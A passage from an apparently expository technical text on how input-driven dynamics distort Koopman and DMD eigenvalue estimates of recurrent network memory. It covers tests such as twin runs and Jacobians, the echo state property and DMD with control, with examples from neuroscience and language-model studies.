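*Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2024) reports the same problem in larger simulations. The simulations used 100 random linear systems with six state dimensions, two of which controlled a simulated behaviour. Each system received its inputs from a separate two-dimensional system. Methods that ignored the inputs gave inaccurate estimates of the two eigenvalues related to behaviour, even with a million samples and eight-dimensional models. Eight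 dimensions are enough for the system's six eigenvalues and its input's two, but the eigenvalues of the two dimensions that best predicted behaviour were still wrong.

Climate scientists use a close relative of DMD called the linear inverse model, and they face the same difficulty with slowly varying weather. Lien, Kuo and colleagues (2024) describe a warning sign in *Colored-LIM*. When white noise drives a linear system, the estimated eigenvalues are the same whatever the lag, meaning the number of steps between the states being compared, but with correlated noise they depend on it. For the unit with a = 0.5 and r = 0.9, regressing over k steps and taking the k-th root to convert back to one step gives the following values.

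| Lag | Eigenvalue per step | Implied memory horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.966 | 131 steps |
| 5 steps | 0.926 | 60 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.914 | 51 steps |
| 20 steps | 0.907 | 47 steps |

The drift shows that something is wrong, but at longer lags the estimate approaches the input's eigenvalue, 0.9, rather than the network's, because the input's component decays more slowly. Lien and colleagues also note that nonlinearity can make the estimate depend on the lag, so the drift doesn't identify the cause.

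Their own method corrects for correlated noise without recording the noise. It uses the correlation function of the measured variables and its first three derivatives near zero lag. If the correlation time of the noise is known, they can solve for the system's dynamics. Otherwise, they fit the correlation time as well. With a single variable, swapping the network's time scale with the noise's leaves the correlation function unchanged, so the two can't be told apart unless the noise's correlation time is known.

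They add that their method doesn't reduce to the classical one as the noise becomes white. *On the White-Noise Limit of the Colored Linear Inverse Model* (2026) shows, however, that only the derivative formulas break down in that limit, while the system itself becomes the classical one. This fits the formula (a + r)/(1 + a r), in which the bias disappears smoothly as r goes to zero.

Another common check is whether the prediction errors are correlated over time. For the one-step fit with a = 0.5 and r = 0.9, Bercu and Proia's results imply a correlation of 0.43 between neighbouring errors, which would be easy to detect in a long recording. But a unit with a = 0 has no memory and only passes on its last input, so its state is exactly as persistent as the input. With the same input, the fitted eigenvalue is 0.9 and the errors are uncorrelated. The check therefore works only when the network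 contributes some of the memory.

### Inputs that change the dynamics

So far the input has only added to the state, and independent inputs have been harmless. They are not harmless when they multiply the state. A simple example is a unit that tracks parity, meaning whether it has received an even or odd number of ones:

s(t+1) = s(t) (1 − 2u(t)).

The state s starts at +1. An input of 0 leaves it unchanged and an input of 1 flips its sign, so s is +1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number. Changing the first input would reverse the state at every later step, so its effect never fades.

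Suppose each input u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since s² is always 1, the regression slope is the average of s(t+1) s(t), which equals the average of 1 − 2u. Because 1 − 2u is equally often +1 and −1, the fitted eigenvalue is 0, so the memory appears to vanish immediately even though it is perfect.

If instead each input is 1 with probability p, the fitted eigenvalue is 1 − 2p, so it changes with the inputs even though the unit and its memory stay the same. It is 0.8 when one input in ten is a 1, which implies a horizon of about 21 steps, and −0.8 when nine in ten are.

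A larger dictionary can't help here either, because s takes only two values, so every function of it is a combination of s and a constant, which the fit already includes. Adding delays doesn't help, because when the inputs are fair coin flips, the states are also independent fair coin flips, and past states give no information about the next one. Even adding the input as a separate linear term, as DMDc does, leaves the coefficient on s at zero, since the input multiplies the state.

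The eigenvalue 1 − 2p is the factor by which the unit's expected state, averaged over random inputs, shrinks at each step. This average goes to zero because some input sequences leave the unit at +1 and others at −1, although the state's magnitude stays 1 in any one sequence.

Gates in a GRU multiply the state in much the same way, because the fraction of its old value that a unit keeps, 1 − z, depends on the input. For simplicity, suppose that z depends only on the current word, that words are independent, and that the candidate values average zero and are independent of the old state. Suppose also that the unit keeps 99% of its value on 95% of words and only 10% on the other 5%, perhaps at full stops.

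The fitted eigenvalue is the average share of the unit's memory kept per word, 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.9455, which gives a horizon of 82 words. This single value can't represent a memory whose length depends on the input. A full stop keeps only 0.1 of the memory, while every other word keeps 0.99, which alone would give a horizon of 458 words. Along a typical sequence these shares multiply, so the average rate is their geometric mean, 0.883 per word, and the horizon is only 37 words.

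Correlated inputs and changing gates can occur together. Tanh networks have no gates, but their inputs still change the dynamics to the extent that they push units toward saturation.

### Tests that separate the network from its inputs

Researchers often can't resolve the ambiguity in brain recordings, because most of the inputs are unknown. With an artificial network, they have the weights and can choose the inputs, so they can run several direct tests. The table gives the expected results for the linear unit with a = 0.5 and r = 0.9 and for the parity unit with fair coin flips.

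| Test | Linear unit | Parity unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the original recording | 0.966 | 0 |
| Change the input statistics | 0.5 with r = 0 | 0.8 with p = 0.1 |
| Hold the input constant | 0.5 for any constant | 1 for u = 0, −1 for u = 1 |
| Run twice on the same inputs | difference halves at each step | difference keeps its size |
| Compute the derivative from the weights | 0.5 at every step | +1 or −1 at every step |

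One way to detect distortion is to keep the weights fixed and record the network again on inputs with a different time scale. For text, the easiest change is to shuffle the words. Shuffling within each review removes the correlation between neighbouring words but keeps the review's overall tone, so it is better to draw words from the whole collection. An eigenvalue that belongs to a linear network should stay the same when the inputs change. The linear unit's estimate falls from 0.966 to 0.5, so the first value was mostly an effect of the input.

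In a nonlinear network, a change in the eigenvalue is harder to interpret, because shuffled text may drive the state into regions that it never reaches on normal text, and the network may really forget at a different rate there. If the eigenvalue hardly changes under very different inputs, that is good evidence that it is a property of the network, but if it changes a lot, the other tests are needed to find out why.

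The classical theory applies when the input is held constant. The researcher starts the network from many states that it visited during its task, holds the input at one value, and fits a matrix with a constant term to the short recordings that follow. The linear unit gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 for every constant input, in addition to the usual eigenvalue of 1 for the constant function. The parity unit gives 1 for one input and −1 for the other. Such a large difference between constant inputs shows that the input changes the dynamics and that averaging over inputs will hide this change.

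This approach has the same limitation as fixed-point analysis. A network that never normally receives the same word fifty times in a row may behave quite differently when it does. Shorter runs reduce this problem but make slow components hard to measure.

**Running the network twice.** The two runs receive exactly the same inputs but start from slightly different states. For the linear unit, subtracting one update from the other cancels b u(t), and the difference d follows

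d(t+1) = a d(t).

The difference halves at each step and falls below 1% of its initial value after seven steps, however correlated the inputs are. In the parity unit, the difference sometimes changes sign but never shrinks. The test uses real sequences, so it avoids the artificial conditions of a constant input.

One should take the size of each difference before averaging, because the signed differences in the parity unit cancel out. The type of average also matters. For the GRU unit above, the mean size is multiplied by 0.9455 per word, while the typical size, computed by averaging logarithms, is multiplied by 0.883. After 100 words, the mean is nearly a thousand times the typical size, because a few sequences that happen to contain no full stop dominate the mean.

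Twin runs can also test one fitted component at a time. If the network is linear and the fitted function φ is truly one of its eigenfunctions and linear in the state, then the difference between the two runs, φ(h) − φ(h′), should be multiplied by φ's eigenvalue at every step. Here h and h′ are the states of the two runs. One could apply this test to the film-review network's eigenvalue of 0.9965. After a small change partway through a review, about 70% of the difference in that component should remain 100 words later. If the difference disappears within ten words, the eigenvalue reflects the reviews or the padding more than the network's memory.

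The size of the initial difference also matters. In the single-unit network that stores a bit, twins that start close together quickly become identical, even though the network still stores the bit. The comparison detects such a memory only if the twins start near different stored values. A simple way to arrange this is to give the two runs different texts first and then the same text.

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) did this with an LSTM that predicts the next word. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, split each at a comma followed by "and", and ran the network on the second half after either the original first half or one of 30 unrelated passages. Any difference between the runs during the shared half must come from what preceded it. For each unit in the upper layer, they measured how many shared words it took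 for the difference to fall halfway to its final level.

About 70% of the 635 measurable units had half-lives of less than three words, and only about 13% had half-lives of more than seven. A few still showed a large difference after 20 words. (For an exponential decay to zero, the 1% horizon is 6.6 times the half-life, so half-lives of three and seven words correspond to horizons of about 20 and 46 words.) The ranking of units was fairly stable, and time scales measured on Wikipedia text had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ones.

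When the earlier passage ended with a full stop, however, most units showed little trace of it. Their memory depends on punctuation as well as the number of words, as one would expect if the gates clear the state at a full stop. A decay rate averaged over ordinary text would combine cases where the sentence continues with cases where it ends.

These are time scales of units within a working network, not eigenvalues. A unit with no memory of its own can still differ between the runs for several words if other units keep sending it different signals. The experiment therefore measures how long a difference in context affects a unit's activity, which is often what one wants to know, but it doesn't show where the network stores that context.

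**Computing Jacobians.** Twin runs with a very small initial difference approximate a calculation that one can do exactly from the weights. At each step of a real sequence, let J(t) be the Jacobian at the actual input and state. A tiny difference d then evolves as

d(t+k) = J(t+k−1) … J(t+1) J(t) d(t).

For the linear unit, every factor is 0.5, which contradicts the fitted value of 0.966. For the parity unit, the factors are +1 and −1, so their product always has magnitude 1. For the GRU unit, the factors are 0.99 and 0.1, and their positions in the sequence show which words cause forgetting.

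In networks with several units, one has to multiply the Jacobians in the order in which they occur and measure the result, because averaging their eigenvalues can be badly wrong. Suppose one Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and another has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All the eigenvalues of both are zero, and applying either one repeatedly erases any difference between two states within two steps. But if the network alternates between them, a difference in the right direction doubles at every step.

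Jacobians, like small twin differences, would miss a stored bit that a good Koopman fit under constant input might detect. A fitted eigenvalue can therefore disagree with the Jacobians even when the inputs are not the cause. A large disagreement that disappears when the inputs become independent, as in the linear unit, is much stronger evidence that the inputs caused it.

### The same confound in neuroscience

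Neuroscientists have to distinguish the activity that a brain region generates from the activity that other regions or the senses impose on it. Vahidi and colleagues give the example of a person whose hand follows a target on a screen. If the target moves up and down once a second, the neurons that represent the hand will show a one-second rhythm. If the target slows to one cycle every two seconds, the rhythm will slow too. A model fitted only to the neural activity would represent both rhythms as generated by the brain region.

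To test how inputs distort the estimated eigenvalues, one study changed the input statistics of a simulated brain while keeping its internal dynamics fixed. The simulated brain moved a cursor in three tasks: visiting eight targets around a circle in order, moving from the centre to a random target and back, and reaching for random targets on a grid. Methods that ignored the target positions gave different eigenvalues for different tasks. On the circular task, they gave a rhythm very close to that of the targets, about 0.2 cycles per second. The study's own method, which uses the targets as inputs and prioritizes activity related to behaviour, recovered the correct eigenvalues in all three tasks.

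The simulation shows that the bias can occur in a realistic task because its true eigenvalues are known, but in real recordings they are unknown. Vahidi and colleagues analysed recordings from the motor areas of three monkeys, two of which reached for targets on a grid while the third made sequences of reaches. Methods that ignored the targets gave eigenvalues close to those of the target sequence. The method that included the targets as inputs gave eigenvalues that were farther from those of the target sequence and similar in all three animals.

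That similarity may mean that the method removed an effect of the task, but it could have other causes. The method with inputs also predicted neural activity better than a matching method without them, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the method with inputs could use the target positions.

Adding the targets made little difference to the eigenvalues for methods that modelled all the neural activity rather than just the part related to behaviour. The targets apparently affected a small part of the activity, but it was the part the researchers cared about. An input to a trained network might likewise distort the few components that matter for the task while leaving most of the spectrum unchanged.

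Even in this study, "intrinsic" means only what remains after accounting for the measured inputs, so signals from unrecorded brain regions can still bias the result. *BRAID* (2025), from the same group, extends the approach to nonlinear models and notes that researchers often leave out even easily measured inputs, such as sensory stimuli.

Inputs can also produce activity that resembles movement along a line attractor. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) describes recordings from two frontal areas during decisions based on sensory evidence. For the first 330 milliseconds, the average activity moved along a nearly straight line. But activity on individual trials drifted away from the line, so the line wasn't attracting it. In a model that separated the effects of inputs from those of the region's own dynamics, the early movement came mainly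 from the inputs and the later movement mainly from the dynamics. A single matrix fitted to the whole decision would mix these periods.

An analysis that leaves out the inputs can still be useful. Huang and colleagues built four nonlinear systems by combining two sets of internal dynamics with two sets of input weights, then drove them with smoothed, and therefore correlated, noise. They compared the systems using only two of their 20 variables. Distances from ordinary DMD grouped the systems by internal dynamics moderately well, with a silhouette score of 0.6. A method that included the inputs and allowed for the unrecorded variables scored 0.94.

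All the inputs in that comparison were smoothed noise of the same kind, so the bias probably shifted every fit in a similar direction. Comparing two networks that received inputs with different time scales would be riskier. Because a and r are interchangeable in the formula, the networks could have the same fitted eigenvalue even if one network's memory lasted more than six times as long as the other's.

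## When one operator can still describe a driven network

A Koopman operator requires a state that determines what comes next. When the input varies, the hidden state alone is usually not enough. Four approaches still give a valid linear operator: holding the input constant, expanding the state to include the process that generates the input, averaging over random inputs, and expanding the state to include the whole input sequence. However, the operator's eigenvalues don't always describe the network. The table shows the results for the linear unit h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + u(t).

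| Input | What the observables depend on | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | h | 0.5 and its powers, from the network |
| Repeats every 8 steps | h and the phase of the input | 0.5 and its powers, eight numbers of modulus 1 from the input, and all their products |
| Random and independent | h, with the next input averaged out | 0.5 and its powers, for expected values only |
| Any sequence | h and the whole sequence | every number of modulus 1, from the sequence, and 0.5 if the sequence includes past inputs |

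### Constant input

With the input fixed at c, the network is autonomous and has its own spectrum. Mezić and colleagues define a separate Koopman operator for each value of c. The linear unit settles at 2c, and its distance from that value halves at each step, so h − 2c is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. Only the eigenfunction depends on c. In a tanh network the eigenvalues change as well, so a spectrum found at one input value may not hold at another.

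Delay periods, such as the blanks in the copy task, suit this approach best. It can still work when the input fluctuates slightly. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) proved that a fixed point that attracts all nearby states at every step survives as a stable response if the input stays close enough to its constant value. Nearby states also converge at almost the same rate as under constant input.

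How close the input must stay to zero depends on the network. The unit tanh(1.01h + u), one of their examples, has stable states near ±0.17 at zero input, and it is certain to keep both only if the input stays within about ±0.0007. For the unit tanh(2h + u) from earlier, the limit is about ±0.53, roughly 800 times wider. A weak background input can therefore invalidate the zero-input spectrum of a network that can barely store a bit.

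### Inputs from an autonomous process

Suppose that the input depends on the state s of some other system, which follows its own rule S:

s(t+1) = S(s(t))
h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(s(t))).

The pair (h, s) is autonomous, and it is called a skew product because s evolves independently and drives h. This excludes networks whose outputs affect their later inputs. The Koopman operator maps any function of s alone to another function of s alone, so every eigenvalue of the input process is also an eigenvalue of the pair, whatever the network's dynamics.

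Suppose the linear unit receives u(t) = cos(2πt/8), which repeats every eight steps. Here s is the phase, a whole number from 0 to 7. Observables of the phase have eight eigenvalues, all of modulus 1, at angles that are multiples of 45 degrees. To find the network's part, one looks for a response p(s) that repeats along with the input, so that p(s+1) = 0.5 p(s) + u(s). The solution is

p(s) = 1.357 cos(45°s − 73.7°).

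Subtracting this equation from the unit's update shows that h − p(s) halves at each step. It is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5, and the state is

h(t) = p(s(t)) + 0.5ᵗ (h(0) − p(s(0))).

The lasting oscillation has the input's frequency, and the network affects only its size and its delay, which is about 1.6 steps. The eigenvalue 0.5 appears only in the transient, which falls below 1% of its initial size within seven steps, so a 1,000-step recording that omits the beginning contains practically no trace of that eigenvalue.

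*Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (2020) obtains the full spectrum of such systems by multiplying the eigenvalues of the motion on the attractor by those of the approach to it. In the example, multiplying 0.5 by the input's eigenvalue at 45 degrees gives an eigenvalue that looks like a damped oscillation with a period of eight steps. This eigenvalue doesn't appear in h, but it does appear in h², which contains the product of p(s) and the transient. If a second unit responded to the square of the first, an analyst might attribute the damped oscillation to the network, which doesn't oscillate under constant input.

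Combining two simple systems can even remove eigenvalues. *On the approximation of Koopman spectra for measure preserving transformations* (2018) uses Anzai's skew product as a test case. In this system, one point moves around a circle by a fixed amount per step, and its position determines how far a second point moves around another circle. If the first point stood still, the second would rotate steadily, and its rotation would have ordinary eigenvalues. When the first point moves, observables of its position keep their eigenvalues, but all those that involve the second point belong to a continuous spectrum. The spectra at every constant input are therefore not enough to predict the spectrum under a changing input, even a very regular one.

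### The echo state property

The unit above forgets its starting state and ends up following a response that the input determines. This is the echo state property. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013), in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, define it for a single input sequence that extends infinitely into the past and future: the network has the property if exactly one sequence of states is compatible with those inputs. For the linear unit, that sequence is

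h(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5 u(t−2) + 0.25 u(t−3) + …

The state then depends only on the input history. Even a unit with eigenvalue 0.999, which forgets very slowly, has this property.

A tanh network has the echo state property for all inputs if the largest singular value of W is below 1, which means that W shrinks every vector. A common but weaker test requires only that the eigenvalues of W have modulus below 1. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, by Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, uses analytical examples to show that this isn't sufficient.

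A two-unit tanh network shows how the weaker test can fail. If both rows of W are (2, −2), both eigenvalues of W are zero. Without input, the two units are equal after one step and zero after two, from any starting state. With a constant input of 2 to the first unit and 10 to the second, the second unit stays very close to 1, so the first follows h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t)) almost exactly. This is the unit that stores a bit, so the network's long-run state now depends on its starting state.

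So whether a network has the property depends on its input as well as its weights. Manjunath and Jaeger consider constant zero input the most likely to destroy the property, because tanh is steepest at zero and strong inputs push units into its flat regions. This is true of a single unit but not of the two-unit network. They also proved that if the inputs come from an ergodic source, the property holds with probability 1 or 0, so one typical input sequence is representative of nearly all the others.

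### Hidden states as observations of the input system

If the input process can be run backward, its current state s determines its entire past. A network with the echo state property then settles into states that depend only on s, so h = p(s), as in the period-8 example. *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (2019) calls p the echo state map and proves that it exists and is smooth if W shrinks every vector, and does so by a larger factor than the input process, run backward, can magnify small differences in s.

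Naiman and Azencot leave out the inputs because they treat the hidden states as observations of the system that generates the inputs. The echo state map shows when this assumption is true: the input process must be deterministic and reversible, the network must have the echo state property, and the transients must have died away.

Under these conditions, however, any observable g(h) equals g(p(s)), which is an observable of the input process, so every eigenvalue in the recording belongs to that process. The network determines only which of the input process's components are visible and how large they are. Naiman and Azencot's memory horizons would then measure how slowly something in the input changes, not how long the network retains information.

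Even if one operator predicted the network accurately without inputs, its eigenvalues might belong to the system driving the network. In *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021) prove that when a randomly generated linear network receives typical measurements of a reversible system, the settled network is conjugate to that system. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) reviews a related theorem for nonlinear networks. If the input system has n dimensions and the network has more than 2n + 1 units, then under further conditions a random network has a positive probability of mapping different input states to different hidden states.

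When this happens, h(t) determines s(t), which in turn determines h(t+1). The hidden state appears autonomous, although the input drives it at every step. Even the single unit with period-8 input behaves this way, settling into the values 0.381, 1.191, 1.302 and 0.651, followed by the same four values with a minus sign. All eight are different, so each determines the next. A model with enough observables of h would predict the unit perfectly without knowing its input. Its eight eigenvalues would all have modulus 1, so 0.5 would not be among them.

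An even simpler network passes each input along a chain of units and discards it at the end. All the eigenvalues of its weight matrix are zero, but when it receives the same cosine, its recorded states also yield eigenvalues of modulus 1. Grigoryeva and colleagues show that Takens' theorem, which justifies reconstructing a system from successive measurements, is a special case of their result.

The assumption is more plausible for heartbeats, whose next sample is fairly predictable, than for film reviews.

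### Independent random inputs

Suppose that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution. The next state is then random, but the expected value of an observable one step later depends only on the current state. This defines the averaged, or stochastic, Koopman operator:

(Kg)(h) = E[g(F(h, u))],

where E is the average over u. Črnjarić-Žic, Maćešić and Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Spectrum for Random Dynamical Systems*, study its spectrum for several types of random system. Independence matters because it makes Kⁿg the expected value n steps ahead. If the inputs are correlated, the past carries information about the next input that h alone may not contain. When the next input depends only on the current one, adding the current input to the state solves this problem.

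For the linear unit with inputs of mean zero and variance σ², Kh = 0.5h, so the averaged operator has the correct eigenvalue. The square h² is no longer an eigenfunction, but h² − (4/3)σ² is, with eigenvalue 0.25. As in the case without noise, the product of two eigenvalues is also an eigenvalue, but the product of their eigenfunctions need no longer be an eigenfunction.

Inputs that multiply the state can break this rule for the eigenvalues too. For random linear systems, Črnjarić-Žic and colleagues obtain the eigenvalues from the average of the random matrices' product. The simplified GRU unit from earlier keeps 99% of its value on 95% of words and 10% on the rest, so its averaged eigenvalue is 0.9455. For h², again after subtracting a constant, the eigenvalue is

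0.95 × 0.99² + 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.932,

whereas squaring 0.9455 gives only 0.894. Bramburger (2025), in *On the lattice property of the Koopman operator spectrum*, proves that products of eigenvalues stay in the spectrum for deterministic systems in discrete time but not necessarily for random ones. An eigenvalue that isn't a product of others is therefore weaker evidence of a separate process when the inputs are random.

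The averaged operator can also miss memory in individual runs, as it does for the parity unit, whose fitted eigenvalue was zero under fair coin flips. Exact averages can't show memory that the individual runs lack. If the expected values from two starting states still differ after 100 steps, at least some individual runs must differ too. So with independent inputs, a slow eigenvalue that contributes to the measured state is evidence of memory, but its absence isn't evidence that the network forgets.

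Applying the averaged operator to twin runs, which share their inputs, recovers some of the missing information. For example, two parity units with the same inputs flip together, so the product of their states never changes. This product is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, regardless of how often the input is 1.

*Robust Approximation of the Stochastic Koopman Operator* (2020) shows that standard DMD algorithms converge for random systems if the observables contain no noise, but fail if the observables are noisy. Hidden states read from software have almost no measurement noise, but a delay window poses a similar problem because one of its entries, h(t+1), depends on a random input as well as on h(t). The paper therefore develops a variant of Hankel DMD for random systems.

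### Adding the whole input sequence

*Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems* (Korda and Mezić, 2016) makes any driven system autonomous by adding all its present and future inputs to the state. The enlarged state is h together with the sequence (u(t), u(t+1), u(t+2), …). At each step, the network uses the first input in the sequence, and the sequence then shifts one place to the left. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Dynamical Models via Inverse Problem Solving* (Akrout and Wilson, 2026) uses the same definition.

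This construction includes the other three. The shift does not change a constant sequence, so the construction reduces to the Koopman operator for that input. A sequence with period 8 has only eight shifted versions, one for each phase. Averaging over random sequences gives the averaged operator.

The spectrum now includes that of the shift. Choose any number λ of modulus 1 and define the observable

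φ = u(t) + λ⁻¹ u(t+1) + … + λ^{−(N−1)} u(t+N−1).

One step later, φ differs from λ times its previous value only in the terms for the first input, which has dropped out, and the last, which has just entered. For independent inputs with mean zero and equal variance, the relative error is √(2/N), which is 10% for N = 200 and approaches zero as N grows. Every number of modulus 1 therefore belongs to the spectrum, even if the network has no memory.

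The network's own eigenvalue may also be missing. For the linear unit, the natural candidate for an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5 is

h(t) + 2u(t) + 4u(t+1) + 8u(t+2) + …

The weights double at each step, so the sum diverges unless the inputs decay quickly. Ashwin and Ceni avoid this problem by using input sequences that also extend into the past. The eigenfunction is then h(t) − u(t−1) − 0.5u(t−2) − …, the difference between the actual state and the state that the input history alone would produce.

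None of this is a problem for Korda and Mezić, because they want to predict trajectories rather than interpret a spectrum. They fit only the part of the operator that predicts the network's state and leave out the part that predicts future inputs.

### Several responses to one input

Without the echo state property, the input history may not determine the state. Ceni and colleagues define the echo index as the number of stable responses a network has to a given input sequence. They drove the unit tanh(1.01h + wu) with random inputs between −1 and 1, and varied only the input scale w. With w = 0.0006, the unit had two stable responses, so its starting state still mattered. With w = 0.01, it had one, which switched between the neighbourhoods of the two former resting states. With w = 0.05, it had one that wandered around zero. The recurrent weight, and thus the zero-input spectrum, was the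 same each time.

When a driven network has two stable responses, its operator has an additional eigenvalue of 1. The corresponding eigenfunction labels which response a state will follow, and this label stays constant along each trajectory. In another example, two units switch randomly between two inputs, and for every input sequence one stable response has h₂ above 0.54 and the other has h₂ below −0.54. Once the network has settled, the sign of h₂ never changes. Because the inputs never swap the two labels, the averaged operator detects this memory, although it misses the parity unit's.

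Between the two regions, the label depends on future inputs as well as on the current state. For one random sequence, the boundary was at h₂ ≈ −0.113 at the first step and then moved as the inputs changed. A dictionary of only functions of h can't represent this moving boundary exactly.

Defining the echo state property by whether only one sequence of states is compatible with the input can also be misleading when the kind of input changes. Ceni and colleagues consider the unit tanh(uh / (1 + |h|)), with input u = 2/3 before time zero and u = 1.5 afterwards. Only the sequence that stays at zero is compatible with this input, so the unit formally has the echo state property. But from time zero on, almost every starting state moves to one of two values. If a cue changes the input partway through a task, it is therefore safer to run the network from several states after the cue and check whether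 the trajectories converge.

Ceni and colleagues also trained a network of 500 units to report one of two varying signals, depending on whether the last control pulse was "on" or "off". They then removed the pulses and started the network from 100 random states while the signals continued. Every run converged to one of two complicated responses, one for each context. A recording from only one context would contain no evidence of the other, so finding the extra eigenvalue of 1 requires pooling runs from both.

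Including the pulses changes that eigenvalue. If "on" and "off" pulses each arrive with probability 0.01 per step, only the opposite pulse changes the context, so the context survives a step with probability about 0.99. With the two contexts written as +1 and −1, the expected context one step later is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 times the current one. The averaged operator therefore has an eigenvalue near 0.98, which implies a memory horizon of about 228 steps. This horizon reflects how often the pulses arrive, since the network would hold its context indefinitely without them.

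## Operators that include the input

Another way to handle the input is to record it and include it in the model. In the simplest version, each input adds a fixed contribution to the observables. This model has a single spectrum, but it cannot represent a tanh network exactly. In a more general version, the matrix that acts on the observables depends on the input. This version can represent far more networks, but the eigenvalues of those matrices no longer determine how long a network's memory lasts.

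### DMD with control

DMD with control (DMDc) fits the model

ψ(h(t+1)) = A ψ(h(t)) + B u(t),

where ψ, Ψ_X and Ψ_Y have the same meaning as in extended DMD. Stacking Ψ_X on top of a matrix Υ of the recorded inputs gives a taller matrix Ω, and the least-squares solution is

[A B] = Ψ_Y Ω⁺.

With a dictionary of N observables, the first N columns of the fitted matrix are A, and the rest are B. Proctor and colleagues use the state itself as the dictionary. For large systems, they compute two singular value decompositions, one of Ω and one of the next states. They take the coordinates for a smaller A from the second, because the leading patterns of Ω mix states with inputs.

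A left eigenvector ℓ of A gives a function φ(h) = ℓ · ψ(h) that follows

φ(h(t+1)) = λ φ(h(t)) + ℓ · B u(t).

This kind of model is needed to account for the highlighted words in the film reviews, with ℓ · B u(t) representing the effect of the current word.

Recording the input removes the bias in the unit with a = 0.5, b = 1 and correlated inputs, for which the states alone gave 0.966. Suppose the unit starts at 0 and receives the inputs 1 and 0.8, so its next states are 1 and 1.3. The fit has to satisfy

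1 = a × 0 + b × 1
1.3 = a × 1 + b × 0.8,

which gives b = 1 and a = 0.5. The correlation between inputs no longer matters because the model leaves nothing out. DMDc even recovers 0.5 from the settled response to the cosine with period 8, where the states alone yield only eigenvalues of modulus 1.

However, the inputs must vary enough. In the example where a controller sets u to −h, the state halves at each step, and every pair with a − b = 0.5 fits the data perfectly. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest such pair, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25, without warning, although the true values are 1.5 and 1. If B is already known, Proctor and colleagues subtract B u(t) from each next state and fit A alone, which gives the correct value, a = 1.5.

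Fitting a larger network requires more varied data. In a linear network that has settled under a sinusoidal input, every recorded quantity is a combination of one sine and one cosine, which is enough to fit the two unknown coefficients for one unit and one input. With 256 units and one input, each row of the fit has 257 unknowns, so a settled recording would need at least 129 different input frequencies. Starting the network from many different states also helps, because the transients provide variation that the input lacks.

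Knowing B also helps an analyst judge which eigenvalues matter. If a single input moves a component with real eigenvalue λ by c, the component's squared response, summed over all later steps, is c²/(1 − λ²). This sum is 1.33 when λ = 0.5 and c = 1, but only 0.05 when λ = 0.999 and c = 0.01, even though the second component has a memory horizon of about 4,600 steps. A slow component that the input barely moves may therefore contribute little to the task.

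Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization for a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied DMDc to an LSTM that forecasts electricity use from the previous 96 hourly readings. The LSTM had two layers of 128 units, each with a hidden state and a memory cell, so its full state had 512 numbers. They fitted each layer separately, treated the first layer's output as the second layer's input, and used the state itself as the dictionary. By their threshold, the input could effectively move the state in only 50 of the 512 directions.

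They used A and B to bound the harm that a disturbed input can do. For a linear model, the worst ratio between the size of the response and the size of the disturbance is the largest singular value of

(e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹ B

over all frequencies ω. It is 2 for the unit with a = 0.5 and b = 1. When they disturbed the test data, the observed rise in forecasting error always stayed below their bound. They also designed a feedback signal that corrects the input, and it cut the average squared error by 75% for one kind of disturbance and 59% for another.

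These results show that the linear model was useful, but they are only indirect evidence of its accuracy. Termehchi and colleagues don't report how well it predicts the LSTM's next state, and a loose bound is easy to satisfy. The theorem behind the bound is about the linear model, which Termehchi and colleagues assume is stable. No bound of this kind can hold for a network that stores a bit, because a brief disturbance can flip the bit permanently.

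### When an additive input is exact

Mezić and colleagues state precisely which systems have an exact model of the DMDc form with a finite dictionary that includes the state. After some linear change of coordinates, the state must split into two parts, p and q, that follow

p(t+1) = A₁ p(t) + f(q(t)) + D u(t)
q(t+1) = g(q(t)).

The functions f and g may be nonlinear, but some finite dictionary of functions of q must be closed under g and contain both q and f(q). The input must therefore enter additively and never affect q, the part of the state that carries the nonlinear terms.

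The two-unit network from earlier, in which h₁ decays by 0.9 and h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + h₁(t)², shows the difference. Adding an input to the second unit changes nothing essential:

h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + h₁(t)² + u(t).

The dictionary h₁, h₂, h₁² still works, and A keeps its eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. If the input goes to the first unit instead, so that h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t) + u(t), the square becomes

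h₁(t+1)² = 0.81 h₁(t)² + 1.8 h₁(t) u(t) + u(t)².

The product h₁u depends on both the state and the input, and no fixed A and B can produce it.

The split between the parts of a system that the input affects and the parts it doesn't is not always visible in the original coordinates. Mezić and colleagues give an example with three variables in which the input appears in all three equations. It cancels from the sum of the second and third variables, and this sum halves at every step. All the nonlinear terms are powers of the sum, so five observables are enough for an exact model.

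In any exact model of this form, the input's effect on the state is strictly linear. Writing C for the matrix that reads the state out of the dictionary, repeated substitution gives

h(t) = C Aᵗ ψ(h(0)) + C B u(t−1) + C A B u(t−2) + C A² B u(t−3) + …

Each input makes its own contribution, which depends on how long ago the input arrived but not on any other input. In text, "bad" therefore shifts the state by the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it. The word "not" can add a fixed amount, but it can't reverse the effect of the next word. The artificial sentiment task described earlier required that reversal.

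### Why a tanh network does not fit

Consider one tanh unit, h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + v u(t)), where neither weight is zero. Suppose that it had an exact DMDc model, and allow the input to pass through any function G first, so that the last term is B G(u). Applying C to both sides gives

h(t+1) = C A ψ(h(t)) + C B G(u(t)).

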